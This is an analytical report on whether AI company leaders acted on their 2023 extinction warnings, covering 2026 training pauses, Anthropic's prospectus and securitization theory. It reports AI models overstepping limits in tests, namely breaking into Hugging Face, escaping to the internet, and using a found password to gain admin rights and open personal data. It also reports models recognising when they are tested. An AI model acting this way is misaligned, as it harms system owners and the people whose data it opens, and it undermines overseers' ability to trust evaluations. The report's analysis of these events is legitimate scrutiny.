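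Anthropic showed a different sort of restraint with Mythos, giving the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers did. This lost the company some sales but gained it publicity. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that Anthropic called for an option to pause two months later, days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and that sceptics could read such announcements as business strategy. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though a less clear one in its ability to find them. Anthropic had not invented the danger, but it was a danger to computer systems, so withholding Mythos is only indirect evidence that the company's leaders believe AI could cause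 human extinction.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI stopped internal access to a model that could work on its own for long periods, because staff had seen new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI described these failures in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

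OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and the company said the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune (2026) reported that staff who receive an alert must now pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule may matter more than the two-week pause because it also applies to later models.

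There is less evidence of commercial damage. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had worried it. By 11 September, so many customers were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman was meanwhile talking to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies.

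Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had said that it did not need to slow down, citing a 186-page report on its safeguards. By 1 September it had announced its own pause, after discovering that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests in which the company had deliberately removed some of their normal restrictions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and they could return only when their teams had met set criteria. Moving that many people was a real sacrifice, but it also shows how much Anthropic had trusted a report that proved incomplete within weeks.

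Some people in the industry credited the employees who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Roon, a commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote "Next time let's do it proactively" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

OpenAI's next pause was also reactive. It stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, after one of them had bypassed its security and reached the internet. Altman had told Hawley in 2023 that such a moment might come. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. In September, OpenAI also promised to work for international agreement on when development should "slow or stop". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company published figures that month on how much AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would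 slow down. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled their article on the company's position *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Companies sometimes say competition law makes it hard to slow down together because it restricts agreements between rivals. That is a fair worry about a joint pause, but a Lawfare article explains that the law raises little difficulty for a company that pauses alone, since it makes no agreement. Fear of falling behind is what stops companies from pausing alone.

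### Six weeks, and then 14 days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, to improve its security and make misalignment less likely. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would be longer if progress was too slow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. This is the clearest case since the warnings of a company delaying its work without an accident or a legal order.

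It is less clear how much the delay will hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9 per cent, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Amodei still held about 240 million shares, the rise added roughly $3.5 billion to their value. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise does not show that investors liked the delay, though it evidently did not frighten them.

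The delay is also small compared with how much the work has sped up. A few weeks earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks instead of 52 still does nearly 1.8 times as much as it did the previous year. If anything, this calculation overstates the loss, because Anthropic is delaying one model and can continue other research.

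Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. He proposes that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. On that assumption, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's voluntary rule would add up to 12 weeks, and the 60-to-90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would add up to 12 to 18 months. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. The law might achieve that, but the voluntary rule would not come close, and Anthropic's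 researchers could go on using older models during each wait. Häggström said the inadequacy of the offer left him nearly speechless.

Anthropic could reply that a company that waited a long time on its own would lose its lead without slowing anyone else. But Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, so the company has not promised to keep even this rule.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so studying them would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn human psychology. This helps reconcile signing the extinction statement with refusing to stop, but it does not explain why researchers could not have used a pause to work on security, testing methods or international negotiations.

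### Three verdicts

**Anthropic** has the strongest record. It held back Claude in 2022 and postponed a model in 2026, though no accident had forced it to, and it supported California laws that applied to itself. Its worst lapses were the leaked bill and the loosened promise to stop. Both are consistent with leaders who believe the danger is real but have come to see keeping their company at the frontier as part of the solution. They may well be sincere, but that belief is also the one that would most benefit their business.

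**OpenAI** has the widest gap between what it said and what it did. It asked for licensing but later opposed requiring approval before release, and it promised its safety team computing power that the team never received. Its record on restraint is better. The pauses of 2026 interrupted important work, and the monitoring still costs it money. But OpenAI acted after its models had done something alarming, so the pauses are stronger evidence that it takes incidents seriously than that it believed the warnings of 2023. A company that acts only after an incident would be poorly prepared for a danger that allows no second attempt.

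**Google DeepMind** is the hardest to judge, because Hassabis does not control Google's lobbying or its product launches. DeepMind held back its chatbot Sparrow in 2022, but Google hurried out a rival to ChatGPT the following spring. In February 2025 Google withdrew a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the post defending the new policy. The next month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a full safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept its commitments. There seems to be no public record of Google DeepMind pausing a frontier training run over safety, as both its rivals did in 2026. It may have had no incident that called for a pause, or it may have handled such an incident privately. Its public conduct gives little reason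 either to doubt that Hassabis believes in the danger or to think his belief has changed what Google does.

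## How did the chiefs' warnings change after 2023?

Altman said little about extinction in 2024 and most of 2025. Amodei wrote a long essay about AI's benefits and then returned to its dangers. Hassabis described the risk in much the same way throughout, but by late 2026 he expected general AI sooner than he had before. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both called for slower development.

### Altman goes quiet and comes back

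Shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, Altman told an interviewer that he did not expect AI to wipe everyone out, and that things were heading towards "the best world ever". The statement he had signed six months earlier gave no probability of extinction, so his remarks did not contradict it.

Sam Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, was a bigger change. He wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away but did not mention extinction. The one harm he specified was upheaval in the labour market, which he had also talked about when Senator Blumenthal quoted his 2015 blog post to him.

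Altman still made the older argument. Answering a question at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he described three frightening possibilities: an adversary might get superintelligence first and use it, people might lose control of a system, or society might come to depend on AI so heavily that the models "accidentally take over the world".

Altman returned to the subject without prompting in September 2026. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reported that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories. When Amodei called for the same thing on 12 September, Altman publicly agreed within hours. Two days later he wrote on X that people might lose control of AI, but that pacing the work did not mean stopping it, according to *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.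 He also gave a reason to slow down that applies even for someone who thinks extinction very unlikely. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported him as saying that slowing down would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

### Amodei between hope and alarm

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, is about 14,000 words long and mostly about AI's benefits. He thought AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He explained that he had usually concentrated on risks, partly because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. Critics in 2023 had suspected that the warnings were themselves a way of advertising AI.

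The essay doesn't seem to reflect a lower estimate of the danger. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and in September 2025 he said at an Axios event that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The second phrase is vaguer, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his description of AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain. Quartz remarked that he was speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital". Others thought him too mild. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the complaint that humanity was on a path likely to kill everyone while "the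 responsible one" offered only "a slight moderation".

In September Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such harm is far short of extinction, although he expected the possible damage to keep growing. His warning is much easier to check than the 2023 statement because he described how the harm would happen and gave a period that ends in September 2027.

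### Hassabis's shorter timetable

Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he would not give a probability of doom because nobody knew the risk precisely enough to put a number on it. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He had given a similar reason for signing the extinction statement.

Hassabis's forecast for human-level AI changed more. In 2023 he had said it might be a few years away, and in April 2025 he said five to ten years. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he now expected it within two to three. Someone who thinks the danger is unknown and expects human-level AI sooner than he did before has good reason to sound more urgent. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quoted him on the "precious window" before such systems arrive.

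At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, he called that year's hacking by AI agents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought that existing systems were too weak to do major damage but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not improve.

### A warning that investors can sue over

An executive risks little by speculating in an interview. Mistakes are riskier in a prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. American investors can sue over a serious falsehood or omission in it, even one made in good faith.

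Before Anthropic published its prospectus, The State of AI noted that risk sections exist to warn investors that they may lose money, and expected the company to describe the risk of extinction in more conventional language. But it added that playing down the danger would be awkward because Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, had publicly put the chance that AI could kill humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

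Anthropic kept the warning of "existential risks" and acknowledged that this concern existed "within our organization", as Nolan reported. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that risks took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages of an earlier draft, or 31 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI.

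Much as The State of AI had predicted, Anthropic also described the danger in financial terms, warning that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This warning is useful to investors, though an uninsured loss would matter little compared with human extinction.

Anthropic's central warning was hard to prove false because it said only that AI "could" pose such risks. But the company had a strong legal reason to report incidents that had already happened, because American courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a risk as merely possible after it had occurred. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator,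 then opened somebody's personal information.

Anthropic made other admissions that could hurt sales. It told investors that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which limits what the tests can show. Its models also do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it.

People who give warnings normally want their listeners to act on them, but Anthropic hoped investors would buy its shares anyway. This part of the prospectus is therefore closer to a disclaimer than to Amodei's Senate testimony. Anthropic also told investors that its revenue depended on new models and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. Amodei had called for a slower pace about two weeks before Reuters saw the draft prospectus. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic can release models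 often while improving them more slowly, but investors would probably prefer frequent releases to a slower pace.

### What other large companies admit

Few large companies write about AI this way. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of them, the world's 100 largest by stock-market value in December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked which of 24 AI risks each relevant passage acknowledged, and human reviewers checked the classifications. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

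Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage points. Five subjects made up more than half of the acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyber attacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluing of human creativity.

Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, which is how the extinction argument usually explains humans losing control of AI. Almost no company in the sample mentioned the danger of developers racing at the expense of safety, which a panel of 272 experts had ranked among the most severe risks.

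The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded at the time. The survey therefore shows how unusual Anthropic's prospectus was, but not how the three chiefs' companies behave as a group. It is also some evidence against the idea that fear sells AI, since most of the listed developers wrote about bias but not misalignment. That evidence is limited, because companies don't write annual reports mainly to attract customers, and a company may work on a danger without publicising it.

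### Why did they change?

The most common explanations for the shift are commercial pressure, fear of regulation, the political climate in Washington and a real change of belief, and each is consistent with some of the evidence.

| Explanation | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew | Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public |
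| Fear of regulation | "The Intelligence Age" appeared six days before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed | Amodei's company cautiously supported the same bill |
| Politics in Washington | Altman stressed the race with China after Trump took office | Altman had softened more than a year earlier, and he warned again in 2026 while Trump was calling the danger a hoax |
| Change of belief | Amodei cited faster progress and the Hugging Face attack in 2026 | No comparable discovery in late 2023 had made advanced AI look safer |

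Comparing the chiefs with experts who had no company to protect can help distinguish between these explanations. If new evidence had made extinction look less likely in 2024, those experts should have become less worried too. But in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, up from his earlier estimate of 10 per cent. He is only one expert, but his example makes it harder to attribute Altman's silence to reassuring research.

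Private records would be better evidence than public statements of whether the chiefs changed their minds. If Altman's messages to colleagues in 2024 were as cheerful as his essay, he had probably changed his mind, but if he was still writing to them about losing control of AI, he had changed only what he told the public. Amodei's private messages could be compared with his optimistic essay in the same way, although his public estimates already suggest that his beliefs stayed fairly steady.

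The order of events in 2026 suggests that the companies' own employees also influenced the chiefs. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it. By 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 7 September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing. Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown only after that. Employees may have persuaded them, threatened to leave, or simply learned about the same incidents first.

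For Altman's quieter period, I find no single cause in this record that covers everything, but a change of belief seems the weakest candidate.

 Commercial pressure and the Californian bill both fit its timing better.

### The warnings come back to the speakers

In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". LeCun had made much the same charge in 2023, but Sacks could influence policy from the White House. He was also a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in AI start-ups.

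Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. That is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but it doesn't show that the fear was justified, which Sacks also doubted.

The dispute became more serious in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document that suggested he was worried about existential threats. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He criticised "doomers" for their dark view of humanity.

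Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* countered that the executives had been the doomers themselves, "at least when it was convenient". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* similarly complained that the founders seemed baffled when people believed them. Both had a point, because Altman had never retracted his 2015 post or his signature, so OpenAI could hardly treat fear of extinction as an irresponsible idea from outside.

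Predicting a disaster is different from urging violence to prevent it. Altman had asked for licences and inspectors, whereas the accused man had reportedly called for attacks on technology executives. Gizmodo also blurred the difference between a warning and a threat when it asked why the government didn't jail the executives for making terrorist threats, since Altman had not threatened to harm anyone to get what he wanted.

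The attack nonetheless exposes a gap in securitization theory, whose founders mostly assumed that a government would carry out the exceptional measures. A listener who believes that everyone may die and sees the government doing little may decide to take such measures himself. Any persuasive warning of extinction carries that danger, including one from a professor with no commercial interest in AI.

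### Did AI return to ordinary politics?

Wæver called moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary political bargaining "desecuritization." He generally preferred this to securitizing more issues, because leaders face too little scrutiny in emergencies. The political scientist Lene Hansen later distinguished several ways it can happen, including silencing, when people stop talking about a threat, and replacement, when another threat takes its place.

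Altman left extinction out of his best-known essay. During 2024 and 2025, China replaced runaway machines as the main danger in much of Washington's debate, and Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

An issue can be desecuritized, though, only if an audience has first accepted it as an emergency. By Floyd's standard, which looks for changed behaviour, that had barely happened. Biden had used a wartime law to make companies file reports, but Congress had passed no licensing law. So, strictly speaking, the chiefs made a securitizing move in 2023 and then stopped pressing it. Vuori's approach explains why they couldn't simply drop it, since their critics still held them to what they had said.

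Most of what Altman and Amodei proposed in September 2026 was ordinary politics, though they described the danger as urgent. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

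Amodei's other request came closer to an exceptional measure. He asked Washington for a narrow waiver from competition law so that rival companies could discuss safety without breaking the rules against collusion. This would relax a normal restraint on his industry because of the danger. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and according to Constantin nobody had asked it for one.
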